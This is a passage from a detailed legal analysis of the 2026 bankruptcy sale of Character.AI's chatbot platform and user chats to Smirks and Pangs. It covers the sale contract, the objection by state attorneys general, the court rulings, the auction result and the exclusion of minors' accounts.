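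The representations were meant to protect the buyer, though, and they expired at closing. Contracts for bankruptcy sales commonly end them then because a bankrupt seller pays the proceeds to its creditors and usually shuts down, so there is soon nobody to claim against. When a healthy private company is sold, the representations often last for a year or more, and the buyer can claim money back if they were wrong.

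Suppose the new owner discovered in March 2027 that thousands of accounts marked as adult belonged to 12-year-olds. The contract would not let it recover anything from Character Technologies or require it to do anything about the accounts, but COPPA would require it to act once it knew the children's ages. The attorneys general could still use the signed statements as evidence of what the company had claimed about its users.

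23andMe's buyer had made several promises about what it would do after closing, including permanent deletion rights. Smirks and Pangs made no matching promises. According to Hong, the agreement did not require it to keep the existing privacy protections and did not limit how it could use the data or pass it on.

### What the court order had to include

The contract also required a court order stating, among other things, that the chats and account data could move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties." Those third parties would include users as well as parents, whose permission Texas law may require before a company sells a minor's data. The order would treat a user who left in 2023 and never saw the July 2026 privacy policy the same as one who accepted it.

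If Judge Shannon followed the reasoning in the 23andMe case, state consent laws would apply to the sale even if he adopted the buyer's wording, and he would have to consider any that the attorneys general raised.

The order also had to include a finding that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before closing. If a family learned in the spring that in November a character had encouraged their child to self-harm, they could seek money only from what remained of the bankrupt company, or perhaps from others involved, such as its founders.

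Courts have often allowed this kind of protection. In 2003, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware upheld the sale of the airline TWA free of employees' discrimination claims. But in 2016, a federal appeals court in New York refused to let General Motors use its 2009 sale order to block certain claims over faulty ignition switches, because the car owners had not received proper notice of the sale. The New York decision doesn't bind Shannon, but a Character.AI user who was harmed before the sale and never saw the blog posts could make a similar argument.

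The order would protect the new owner only from claims about what happened before the closing, and many conversations would continue afterward. If a user told a character about suicidal thoughts in December and the character encouraged those thoughts in January, the new owner would be responsible for the January reply. Buying the archive added to the legal risk, because the new owner would also hold the December messages and any risk score the old company had assigned, and a court could take these as signs that it should have known the user was in danger.

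The last of these terms, that the order could not impose obligations Smirks and Pangs had not accepted, most limited what the states could win in court. If Shannon added conditions anyway and the buyer walked away, the buyer would have got its deposit back under most such contracts. Each of the states' nine conditions would therefore need either the buyer's agreement or a judge willing to risk losing the sale.

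Both sides had reserved the right to change the contract, so they could still negotiate. Smirks and Pangs later won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, on terms that exclude under-18 accounts.

### Two requests for deletion

Suppose two adults in California want their chats deleted, and the sale closes on December 31 under the November contract. Ana asks on December 10. Ben hears about the sale later and asks on January 10.

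| | Ana, before closing | Ben, after closing |
|---|---|---|
| **November 16 contract** | No promise that the buyer will honor her request | No promise that the buyer will honor his request |
| **Existing privacy policy** | She can delete her account, but the company may keep some information | Applies if the buyer adopts it or the court order requires it |
| **State privacy law** | A right to deletion, though the deadline may fall after closing | A right to deletion from the new owner |

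Ana can delete her account from her profile page, according to a policy clause recorded by ConductAtlas. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the terms of service, this permanently removes her characters, chats and messages. If the company completes the deletion before December 31, it should have little of her data left to sell.

The privacy policy has exceptions, however. The company may keep information "for legal compliance and to secure our Services," in the wording ConductAtlas captured. This could matter a great deal, because a company facing lawsuits generally has to preserve evidence. If lawyers had set aside a copy of Ana's chats, the sale order would need to specify that the copy stayed with the estate. Terms.Law points out that the company can also keep a character she has shared with other users, even after she deletes her account. If she modeled that character on her late father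 and described his illness, the new owner might receive the description. Deletion also would not undo any training already done on her chats.

If Ana emails a formal request instead of deleting the account herself, California law generally gives the company 45 days to act. For a request made on December 10, the deadline would be January 24, more than three weeks after the closing. The company could transfer her chats while the request was pending, and she might have to ask again. A short clause in the sale order could have required the buyer to complete any unfinished deletions.

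Ben would be dealing with a company that never promised him anything. The contract let the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, decide whether to keep the old policy. The company might well do so, since that is easiest when taking over a running app. If it presented the policy to users as its own and then ignored it, regulators could accuse it of deception.

State law would give Ben more rights. California lets people ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them. A buyer could argue that it had collected Ben's old chats from Character Technologies, not from Ben. That argument would be weak if the buyer still ran the account he had typed them into, and stronger if it had closed the app and kept the archive. It would be harder to make in Virginia, where the right to deletion also covers data that a company obtained about a person from someone else.

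The new owner could also use Ben's chats for training or sell them in the ten days between the closing and his request. California law would generally require it to tell anyone it had sold them to that they should delete them, unless notifying them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

If Ben lived in a state without a general privacy law, he would depend mostly on the buyer's policy. A condition in the sale order would help him more than it would help Ana, who could act while the old policy was still in force.

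### Why a buyer would want these terms

Lawsuits had already deterred earlier buyers, and a single wrongful death verdict could cost more than the $10 million Smirks and Pangs was paying. Without protection from old claims, Smirks and Pangs might have offered much less or nothing. The families might not have been better off, since the company they had claims against would have had even less money.

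The buyer also had a good reason to insist on knowing its obligations in advance. It had set its price for a platform that was already losing money, and if the judge added expensive age checks at the hearing, it would pay the same price for a business that cost more to run.

The consent term is harder to defend, but there is a practical case for it. Most people ignore emails asking for permission, so requiring everyone to agree before the closing would leave many active users with empty accounts. That would break the product, because a language model does not remember a user from one message to the next. Each time the user writes, the software sends the model the character's description and some of the earlier conversation to use in its reply. Without the saved chats, a character a user had talked to for a year would respond as if they had just met.

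This explains why the buyer needed the chats of people who still used the app, but not why it needed those of the roughly nine in ten users who had left. The buyer could have kept every old chat locked until the user logged in and agreed to the transfer. Active users would have lost almost nothing, and the buyer would have had to ask only people who were already using the app. The ombudsman in the 23andMe case had suggested something similar.

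Someone would still have had to store the locked chats, pay for the storage and delete any that nobody claimed. Character Technologies was likely to shut down after the sale, so the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, would probably have had to do this. The plan would therefore have worked only if the court order required the buyer to keep the chats locked.

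## The objection by 42 attorneys general and the judge's ruling, November 20 to 27, 2026

In late November, the attorneys general objected to the terms on which Smirks and Pangs would get the chats, and to its role as the opening bidder. They asked for protections in the sale order, which judges seldom add unless someone requests them. On November 24, Judge Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, on condition that Character Technologies name the investor behind Smirks and Pangs. The ruling let the bid open the auction but did not approve the sale.

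### Two objections

The states filed one objection to Disney's $20 million license, which included no user data, and another to the sale of the platform, accounts and chats to Smirks and Pangs. News reports sometimes confuse the two objections.

Accounts disagree about when the states objected to Disney's license. Giella gives November 11, and another account gives November 20. Duncan, in a release dated Monday, November 23, says "earlier this week." November 20 is probably closer, since Harrison Dupré, writing on November 27, also places the states' move in the previous week. But she describes it as a protest over children's data, which fits the second objection better. The Illinois Attorney General dates that second objection to November 23, but the file name on the court's online docket appears to contain the date November 21. The states may have filed both objections at the end of one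 week and announced the second at the start of the next.

Forty-one states and the District of Columbia signed the second objection. TechSpot counts 42 states, apparently including the District as one. Florida, which had joined the October filings separately, signed this one with the others. Alabama, Arizona, Iowa, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, New Mexico, Texas and Wyoming did not sign. Texas is the most notable absence. Its law requires a parent's permission before a company sells a minor's data, which is one of the most direct obstacles to the transfer. Other states could still cite that law, but Texas enforces it.

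Dan Rayfield of Oregon announced the objection on November 23, and his office posted the document. He called the objection the next step in a child safety initiative he had launched the week before. Keith Ellison of Minnesota had joined the October notice, and in November his office and others put out what TechSpot calls "nearly identical press releases." Rob Bonta of California announced on November 24 that he had joined the coalition. Constantin reported that Bonta called the company's conduct "illegal under federal and California law."

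### Whether the complaints about the deal hold up

The states complained first that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor users' requests to opt out or delete their data, and that nothing in the deal limited what the buyer could do with the chats. They described the contract correctly. Rijo had already found that the promises about users' privacy ended at closing.

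The complaint went too far as a description of the buyer's legal duties. About 20 states have general privacy laws, and two companies cannot cancel people's rights under those laws by omitting those rights from a contract. For people in the other states, the complaint was almost literally true.

The company had reminded users that they could delete their accounts or export their data, Giella reports. This was useful advice in November, but it did not cover what would happen in January. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the chief executive described the new owner as "committed to upholding" the company's safety standards, but a seller's press release does not bind the buyer.

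The second complaint was that once the sale closed, the buyer could give the chats to an affiliate or a later owner without notifying anyone, according to the Illinois Attorney General. The buyer could also sell the data separately from the company. State privacy laws would put some limits on a direct sale of data, since many of them let people refuse one, but they would do much less to limit a sale of the whole company.

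Suppose Smirks and Pangs ran the app for two years and an advertising firm then bought Smirks and Pangs. The same company would still hold the chats, but a different owner would decide how to use them. 23andMe used this loophole when it put its data into a subsidiary and sold the subsidiary. Investment funds make money by selling the companies they buy, so a later sale is quite likely. A useful ban on resale would therefore have to cover a change in the company's ownership as well as a sale of the files. The states' request had precedent. RadioShack's buyer agreed not to pass on customer data, and 23andMe's buyer accepted limits on selling or merging the business.

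The third complaint, as the Illinois Attorney General described it, was that Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures and the legal trouble it could face, but had not shared it with the court, the states or users. Bidders usually read confidential files before making an offer and promise to keep them secret. The signed contract also contained statements about minors, age checks and the company's dealings with attorneys general. Sellers often attach private lists of exceptions to such statements, so some of the safety information may have been in such a list.

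A company facing lawsuits has an obvious reason not to publish its own failures, but it can give documents to the judge and the ombudsman under seal. Shannon would have to decide whether the sale was proper, and it is hard to see why he should know less about the platform's dangers than a fund considering buying it. The complaint is a good reason to give the court the files but a weaker one to reject the sale. The states could have demanded the documents using their own investigative powers, which a bankruptcy does not suspend, but the auction was eight days away.

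Fourth, the states said the chatbot service itself "appears to violate" their laws against unfair and deceptive practices. Much of the public evidence for this comes from Kentucky's lawsuit, which alleges that the platform did not effectively check ages or get parents' consent, and that its design "induced" young children to disclose personal and emotional information, according to The Record. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) suggested in May that the case might signal a wave of enforcement. No court had ruled on the allegations.

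Even if the states were right, that would not necessarily bar the company from selling the service. Section 959(b) of the federal law on the courts requires a bankrupt company to operate lawfully. The states also relied on that rule in the 23andMe case. *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Walsh's ruling in that case, addressed it near the end, with the states' remaining objections, and approved the sale anyway. The usual remedy for an unlawful service is to make its operator change it. The states seem to have wanted that too, since they asked for safeguards and did not ask Shannon to shut the app down.

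Their last complaint was that nobody knew who was behind Smirks and Pangs. It was the only one the judge dealt with before the auction.

### The laws the states relied on

In their objection, quoted by Hong, the states argued that "state law bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information." They emphasized sensitive chats and chats that users wrote as minors. They also argued that the platform could not be transferred without the safeguards that consumer protection and chatbot laws require.

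| Law | Whom it protects | How it helps the states | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **COPPA** | Children under 13 | Requires a parent's verified permission before a company shares a child's data | Does not cover teenagers, and often depends on the company knowing the child's age |
| **General state privacy laws** | Residents of the states that have them | Give people deletion and opt-out rights, with extra limits on selling minors' data in some states | Usually do not count the transfer of a whole business as a sale |
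| **State consumer protection laws** | Consumers of any age | Prohibit a company from misleading people about their data | Depend on what the company promised |
| **Chatbot safety laws** | People who use the app | Set safety rules that a new owner must follow | Mostly regulate what a chatbot does, and say little about who may own old chats |

COPPA, the strictest of them, covers online services aimed at children under 13 and general services whose operators actually know a user is under 13. Before collecting, using or sharing a child's personal information, the operator has to tell a parent and get permission in a way that makes it likely the parent is the one giving it. A parent might sign a form, make a card payment or talk to trained staff by video. State attorneys general can enforce COPPA in federal court without waiting for the FTC.

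Its weakness in this case is the platform's minimum age of 13. Younger children had to lie about their age to get an account, so the company could say it did not know they were under 13. Kentucky's allegation that the company's own statistics had a category for that age group is therefore important. If the company knew which accounts those were, it would have trouble defending a transfer without parental permission. If it had also never obtained permission to collect the data, the better remedy would be to delete the chats, as the FTC required Toysmart to do with data from young children.

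COPPA covers only children under 13, and most of the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors presumably belong to teenagers, given the platform's minimum age. The two children whose deaths drew the most attention to Character.AI were 13 and 14. The states therefore could not keep most minors' chats out of the sale with COPPA alone.

Some state privacy laws cover teenagers. California requires a business to get permission before it sells the data of someone it knows is under 16, and Maryland bans the sale of data about people under 18. But California's exception for the transfer of a whole business also covers teenagers' data, and Maryland and many other states have similar exceptions. These exist so that an ordinary merger does not require millions of permission requests. Without them, the rules would block much of the deal.

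The states' best reply is that the exception assumes the buyer will carry on the business under the same rules. In California, it applies only if the new owner uses the data as the privacy law requires. Smirks and Pangs had promised nothing about how it would use the chats, so the company was claiming the exception while offering little evidence that the buyer would meet its terms. A judge could resolve this by writing those terms into the order.

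Consumer protection laws have no such exception. They generally prohibit unfair and deceptive practices and apply to both adults and children, so they cover more of the archive than any other law on the list. A state can argue that a company deceived people if it collected their secrets under one set of promises and then sold them under different ones. The argument still depends on what Character.AI's privacy policy promised, and the company had a reasonable defense on that question.

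The states that opposed the 23andMe sale to the end lost, even though they had laws written specifically for genetic data. The states had weaker statutes in Character.AI's case, since none of the laws they named publicly was as specific to chats. But they had a much better argument about the buyer, because Smirks and Pangs had made none of the promises that 23andMe's buyer had.

### The chatbot laws of January 2027

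According to TechSpot, New York, Connecticut, California and Colorado have passed chatbot laws that take effect in January 2027, and Character.AI might violate them once they apply. New York's law on AI companions was already in force, as was California's first companion chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026. The California law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also regularly remind them that they are talking to software and take steps against sexual content.

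The contract required Smirks and Pangs to close the sale by December 31, the day before the new laws would start to apply. If the sale closed that day, Character Technologies would never have to run the platform under those laws, and the buyer would have to comply on its first full day. Most of Character Technologies' engineers had already left for Disney, so it is unclear who would have done the work needed to comply.

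The states' claim that the platform could not be sold without these safeguards is still hard to support. A law about how a chatbot must behave does not normally prevent its owner from selling it, even if the chatbot has violated that law. The new owner would have to comply with the law after the sale.

A judge could easily accept a more modest version of the argument. Sale orders often include a sentence confirming that nothing in them frees the buyer from government regulation. Such a sentence would have imposed no new obligations on Smirks and Pangs, and it would have prevented anyone from later arguing that the order's broad protection for the buyer overrode a state's chatbot law.

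### What the states asked the judge to do

The states wanted Shannon to reject the sale terms, refuse Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder and deny it the $350,000 break-up fee. They also argued that any sale had to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and include conditions to protect users. These demands went further than their October notice, which would have let a buyer receive children's chats if users first had a chance to delete them.

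The company could fairly easily leave minors' accounts out of the transfer and hold or destroy them separately, at least when users had given their real ages. It had those users' birthdates, and since late 2025 it had also tried to identify minors who claimed to be adults. Minors could no longer have open-ended chats on the platform, so the buyer would lose little of their ongoing use.

"Other sensitive data" is much harder to identify. Users don't label a conversation as sensitive when they start it, and an adult might spend three weeks writing a detective story with a character and then mention a miscarriage. The company would have to run software over everyone's chats to find every passage like that, and the software would miss some and wrongly flag others. Removing only the chats with therapist and doctor characters would be easier, but it would miss people who confided in a character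 playing a friend.

Keeping adults' old chats locked until each user agreed to the transfer would probably have worked better, because it would protect confessions without anyone having to find them first. The states' request was more useful as an opening position than as wording for a judge's order.

The request about the fee mattered less, since $350,000 was a small part of the price. Refusing Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder would have had larger consequences. It was the only publicly named bidder for the platform, and the auction was a week away. If it had withdrawn and no other bidder had appeared, the app might have closed, leaving the estate with the archive and very little money to look after it.

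### The hidden backer

When the states objected, the contract did not name a parent company or any investors in Smirks and Pangs. According to the Illinois Attorney General, it also allowed foreign investors, whose names would be disclosed only to Character.AI. The states therefore could not tell who would control the chats or whether anyone with money would be held responsible for a leak. TechSpot similarly wrote that regulators could not assess how such a buyer would store or secure the data.

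The states also pointed out that the contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire only one of Character.AI's employees, its top lawyer. The company had told the court that it had no ties to the bidder. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because the job was part of the deal, and a buyer taking on this many legal problems has good reason to want the person who knows them best. But a lawyer who expects a job with one bidder may want that bidder to win.

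Courts in the region have taken this kind of problem seriously since 1986, when the federal appeals court that covers Delaware reviewed the sale of Abbotts Dairies, a bankrupt company. The buyer had offered the dairy's chief executive a well-paid job, and the appeals court sent the case back because the bankruptcy judge had not ruled on whether the buyer acted in good faith. A judge can hardly find that a buyer acted in good faith without knowing who owns it. Shannon would need to make that finding at the sale hearing if Smirks and Pangs wanted protection against a later appeal, so the buyer's backer could not realistically have stayed hidden from him for long.

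On November 19, Character Technologies asked the court for permission to keep the backer's name confidential. According to Hong, the company called the information "commercially sensitive" and argued that publishing it could reveal the backer's investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete in AI. The company acknowledged that openness is a key part of bankruptcy and said it had withheld only what it believed was necessary to prevent harm.

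Bankruptcy law lets judges protect confidential business information, and the argument for keeping the buyer's name secret has some basis. A fund that planned to buy several chatbot companies might have to pay more for the second if everyone knew about the first. But that harm is small compared with leaving millions of people unaware of who was about to own their conversations. The name was also close to the minimum anyone needed to judge the buyer, and it revealed nothing about the fund's plans for the app or what it thought the chats were worth.

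### The ruling of November 24

Like the states, the U.S. Trustee and Lucy Thomson, the consumer privacy ombudsman, had opposed the bidder's designation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Giella cites. Thomson had been in the job for less than a week.

Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on Tuesday, November 24. Harrison Dupré reports that the judge made his approval conditional on the company revealing who was behind it, and that the company agreed. It named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Giella reports that the disclosure came before the approval. The two accounts can both be true if the judge stated his condition first and gave his approval once the company had met it. The U.S. Trustee and Thomson withdrew their objections to the designation after they learned the name.

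Faisal adds that Smirks and Pangs was wholly owned by Octave Fund I, a venture fund that Octave Advisors manages. This ownership gave the states a firm to investigate and negotiate with, but it did not make Octave responsible for what Smirks and Pangs did with the chats.

It also left part of the states' complaint about foreign investors unresolved. Venture funds raise money from other investors and rarely publish their names, so the name "Octave Fund I" shows who manages the money but not who supplied it. Most such investors have no say in running the companies a fund buys. Since 2025, a Justice Department rule has also restricted deals that would give China, Russia and a few other countries access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data. The sale order could have resolved the rest of the concern, with little burden, by requiring the buyer to report its main investors to the court.

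Shannon ruled that Smirks and Pangs could open the auction despite the states' objection, but he did not decide whether it could buy the chats, or on what terms. He could still reject the sale in December. The U.S. Trustee and Thomson had withdrawn their objections to Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, but that did not mean they accepted its plans for the data.

Competing bids were also due at noon on November 24, so anyone preparing a rival offer had little or no time to use what the ruling revealed. A bidder might have been more confident against a small venture fund than against an unnamed investor that could have been a large technology company. If Character Technologies had named Octave on November 14, rival bidders would have had ten days to take that into account.

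### Reports that still called the bidder anonymous

Several articles still described the buyer as unknown after the company had named Octave. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) referred to an anonymous buyer on November 26, and TechSpot wrote the next day that the bidder had no listed parent company or investors. Hong's article of November 30 covered the request for secrecy but named no backer. On December 2, Bot Mutiny again called the bidder anonymous, citing a TechCrunch story from the day before. Dent's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (2026) still referred to a "mystery company" on December 3.

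The most likely explanation is the attorneys general's press releases. The states wrote their objection before the company named Octave, and offices kept publishing announcements based on it for days afterward. The Illinois release, which calls the first bidder anonymous, came out on the day of the ruling. Constantin's November 26 article reports the states' complaint that the contract named no investors, and then the disclosure of Octave.

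## The auction and the revised terms on minors' data, December 1 to 6, 2026

Character Technologies held its auction on December 1 and announced the results the next day. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid that the company valued at over $32 million, and Disney won its license and certain legal claims for $20 million, the price it had offered from the start. The announcement also included a new term that the accounts of users under 18 would not go to Smirks and Pangs.

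### What the winning bid was worth

The company announced only the total. Faisal and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) both put the cash at $24.7 million, which leaves at least $7.3 million in some other form.

Neither article explains the rest, which is probably mostly debts the buyer agreed to take over, since the opening bid was also $10 million in cash "plus assumed liabilities." According to The News International, the deal covers 58 server and AI infrastructure contracts, three more than in November. Someone has to pay the overdue bills on those contracts before the contracts change hands, and if the buyer does, the company can count the payment toward the price. A stalking horse bidder can often count its break-up fee toward a higher bid too, but that would account for only $350,000.

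The fair comparison is therefore between $10 million and $24.7 million in cash, not $32 million. The cash price still more than doubled. Faisal reports that Immersive Holdings, the backup bidder, offered $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration, so Smirks and Pangs evidently had real competition.

All creditors can share in the cash from the sales, in the order set by bankruptcy law, but a debt that a buyer assumes helps only the supplier who is owed it. The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, including at least $5.5 million that Disney had already paid. The company owed more than $50 million, not counting the costs of the bankruptcy, so its ordinary creditors will probably not get all their money back.

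The higher price also weakens the case for hurrying. At the August rate of loss, a two-week delay to work out better privacy terms would cost about $4 million, much less than the $14.7 million the auction added to the cash price. The effect of excluding minors' accounts on the bids is less clear. The price rose even though the buyer would get fewer accounts, but the bidders may not have known about the exclusion when they made their offers.

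### The company's defense of the sale

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company disputed "some public reports" and said the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer." It said Smirks and Pangs was buying the platform to keep it running, and that user information would move with the platform so that people could still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories "without interruption."

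The server contracts support this, because a buyer that only wanted a file of old conversations would have little reason to take over 58 contracts for running a chatbot service or to pay the overdue bills on them. But a company can run the app and also use the chats to train new models, target ads or earn money from a later sale. Uninterrupted access also doesn't justify transferring the chats of people who stopped using the app years ago.

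The announcement also described Smirks and Pangs as committed to "maintaining the high safety and privacy standards that Character.ai has upheld." If the new owner made the same promise to users and then broke it, a state could accuse it of deception. But the promise is vague, and Character.AI's privacy policy already let the company use chats to train models, develop products and market its services, so a buyer could do the same and still claim to have kept the promise.

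### Who counts as an under-18 user

The company said in one sentence of its auction announcement that Smirks and Pangs would receive neither the accounts of under-18 users nor "their associated data." The company did not explain how it would decide who was under 18.

If the exclusion is based on the birthdates users entered, it would cover a little under a tenth of the U.S. accounts the states counted. The sale would still include about 19.5 million accounts, including those of children who had claimed to be adults.

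The company has been able to find some of those children since late 2025, when it introduced age assurance. But the checks were meant to keep minors out of open-ended chats, so they probably covered mainly people still using the app. A 14-year-old who signed up in 2023 with a false birthdate, talked to a therapist character for six months and then left would still be a minor in December 2026. Her account would look like an adult's unless the company had checked old accounts. Most people who ever used the platform have left it, so this gap could be large.

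The company could narrow it by running age-estimation software over the old accounts before the sale closed and holding back any that seemed to belong to a child. The software would make mistakes, especially with adults who role-played as students, but an adult who still used the app could prove their age and get the account back. The company could be more cautious with accounts nobody had opened in years, since few people would notice if it held back too many.

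People who gave their real age but have since turned 18 are a separate problem, because "under-18 users" most naturally means people who are under 18 when the sale closes. The states' count dates from March 13, 2025, more than 21 months before the planned closing. If the 2.1 million accounts were spread evenly across ages 13 to 17, about 36% of the holders, or roughly 750,000, would be adults by December 31. The real share could be quite different, because the company has not published the ages. On this reading, the buyer would still receive many conversations that these users had with chatbots as children.

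Sorting by the date of the chat would work better. The company has the birthdates that users gave and presumably knows when they wrote each message, so it could hold back everything a user wrote before turning 18. An 18-year-old who still used the app might not want to lose most of their history with a character they had talked to for two years. The company could ask those users whether they wanted to keep the older chats.

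### What "associated data" includes

A minor's associated data presumably includes their chats, profile, IP addresses and any risk score. Characters that minors created are harder to classify. Minors could publish them until December 2024, and some may still be popular with adults. If a character counts as its creator's data, excluding it from the sale would break the company's promise that adult users would keep their characters. If it doesn't, the buyer would get whatever the child wrote in its description. The company could keep the character but remove the creator's name and check the description for personal details.

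The exclusion also affects minors who still use the platform. The company's 2025 change "was not a complete ban," as the Kentucky Attorney General pointed out, because minors could still use other features such as Stories. If their accounts don't transfer, they will presumably lose access at closing, unless the new owner lets them sign up again. A 16-year-old who wants to keep an account therefore has a reason to claim to be 18 before the sale closes. The company could prevent some of this by requiring proof for birthdate changes, or by using the ages on file before December 2.

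The company also mentions only Smirks and Pangs in that sentence. If that sale fell through, Immersive would have the right to buy the platform, and the company did not announce whether the same exclusion would apply to Immersive. A sale order could settle this by barring the transfer of minors' data to any buyer.

### Models trained on minors' chats

The sale includes the AI models. The states had asked in November to exclude models trained on sensitive data, but the company announced no exception for models trained on minors' chats. If Kentucky is right that the company trained its models on minors' disclosures, the buyer could still benefit from those chats even though the accounts are excluded.

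Excluding every model trained on minors' data could take away one of the new owner's tools for keeping children out of adult chats. Software that estimates a user's age from their behavior usually learns from examples of both adults and children, and Character.AI may have built its age checks that way. A narrower rule could exclude only the models that write characters' replies. The company's training records may show which of those models learned from accounts it knew belonged to minors.

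### What happens to the data left behind

The company did not announce whether it would delete or keep the minors' chats. It can't delete them all, because Kentucky's lawsuit is partly about children's data and the company generally has to preserve evidence. The chats could show what characters told children and how the company responded when someone mentioned suicide. Families who have not yet sued might also need the chats.

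Leaving the chats with Character Technologies has risks too. After the sale, the company would have little money and few if any engineers, but it would still hold some of the most sensitive records in the case, and someone would have to pay to store and protect them. The company might also offer the chats for sale again. RadioShack left its customer data out of one sale in 2015, then included it in a second auction a few months later.

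The Toysmart case is a better model because the company's lawyers had to keep the customer list until they had resolved all claims and then destroy it. Character.AI's archive is much larger and would need a custodian who knows how to secure it, but the same arrangement could work. The sale order could set aside money for storage, limit access to people involved in the lawsuits and set a date for deletion. It could also let families request a copy of their child's chats before that date.

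### How the terms compare with the states' demands

The comparison below uses the demands and complaints in the states' November objection, as Hong, Jones and the Illinois Attorney General describe them. "Unknown" means the company's short announcement does not settle the point, although the revised contract or the proposed sale order may.

| What the states wanted | What was public by December 6 | Result |
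|---|---|---|
| **Leave out children's chats** | Accounts of under-18 users and associated data stay behind, but the company has not defined the group | Partly met |
| **Leave out other sensitive data** | Adults' chat histories move with their accounts | Not met |
| **Leave out models trained on sensitive data** | The sale includes the AI models, with no announced exception | Not met |
| **Make the buyer follow the privacy policy and honor deletion and opt-out requests** | A general commitment to "high" privacy standards | Unknown |
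| **Limit reuse and resale of the chats** | No limits announced | Unknown |
| **Require legally mandated safety features** | A general commitment to "high" safety standards | Unknown |
| **Reveal who is behind the buyer** | The company named Octave Advisors, but not the investors in its fund | Partly met |
| **Give the court and the states the safety information that bidders received** | No disclosure announced | Unknown |

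The states had also asked Shannon to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder and to deny its break-up fee. He declined the first request. The fee will not matter if Smirks and Pangs completes the purchase.

The exclusion of minors' accounts comes closest to what the states wanted, but no public evidence shows that their objection caused it. Faisal writes only that the exclusion "follows" the objections. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, had urged the court to "change the terms of this auction," as Giella reported, and the terms did change. But the U.S. Trustee had also raised concerns about minors' data, and the ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, was reviewing the sale.

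Smirks and Pangs had its own reasons to leave out the minors' accounts, and a cautious buyer might have asked for the exclusion even if no state had objected. Minors could no longer have open-ended chats, so their accounts were probably worth little to a new owner. The accounts also came with records identifying particular users as children. Holding those records could have created legal duties for the buyer and made it harder to claim later that it didn't know those users were children.

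The attorneys general had apparently not responded publicly to the new terms by December 6. Bot Mutiny reports that North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, put out a press release about the objection on November 30, the day before the auction. On December 3, The News International reported that the states wanted the buyer to remain bound by Character.AI's original privacy commitments. That was their November position, and the article did not mention the exclusion.

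### What the judge had to decide on December 7 and 8

The auction probably gave Shannon little reason to refuse the platform sale, because at least two bidders had competed and the cash price had more than doubled. The terms on user data were harder to judge. He had to decide whether the privacy policy allowed the transfer and, if it did not, whether to approve the sale anyway after considering Thomson's advice and any evidence that the sale would break other laws.

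The exclusion's effect would depend on the wording of the sale order. The buyer and seller had reserved the right to amend their contract, according to Rijo, so a promise that appeared only there might be dropped before closing. The November contract ruled out duties the buyer had not accepted. If the revised one did too, Shannon could not add protections for adults without risking the sale unless Smirks and Pangs agreed. That risk was smaller than in November because Immersive's offer, only $2.2 million lower in cash, was available as a fallback.

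The auction rules allowed objections to changes in a stalking horse's contract, and the exclusion was such a change, so the states could still object to the new terms. They could ask for a definition of "under-18 users" without repeating their objection to the whole sale, which the judge had not yet ruled on.

Disney's deal, including its release from possible claims by the company, also needed approval. *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revised notice to creditors listed ten terms for Disney's sale order, including a release reaching back to "the beginning of time." Lawyers often use that phrase to cover every past claim, known or unknown. The release would make it very difficult for creditors to benefit if someone later found that Disney had paid too little or had hired the staff improperly.

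The company expected to close both sales on or about December 31. Disney's deal originally had to close by December 17, so Disney had presumably agreed to wait. Under the federal bankruptcy rules, a sale order normally takes effect 14 days after the judge enters it. An order entered on December 8 would take effect on December 22, giving the states two weeks to ask for a stay before the sale could close. Companies in a hurry often ask the judge to waive the delay. If Shannon waived it, the sale could close as soon as the parties were ready, and the states would have to act almost immediately to stop it.
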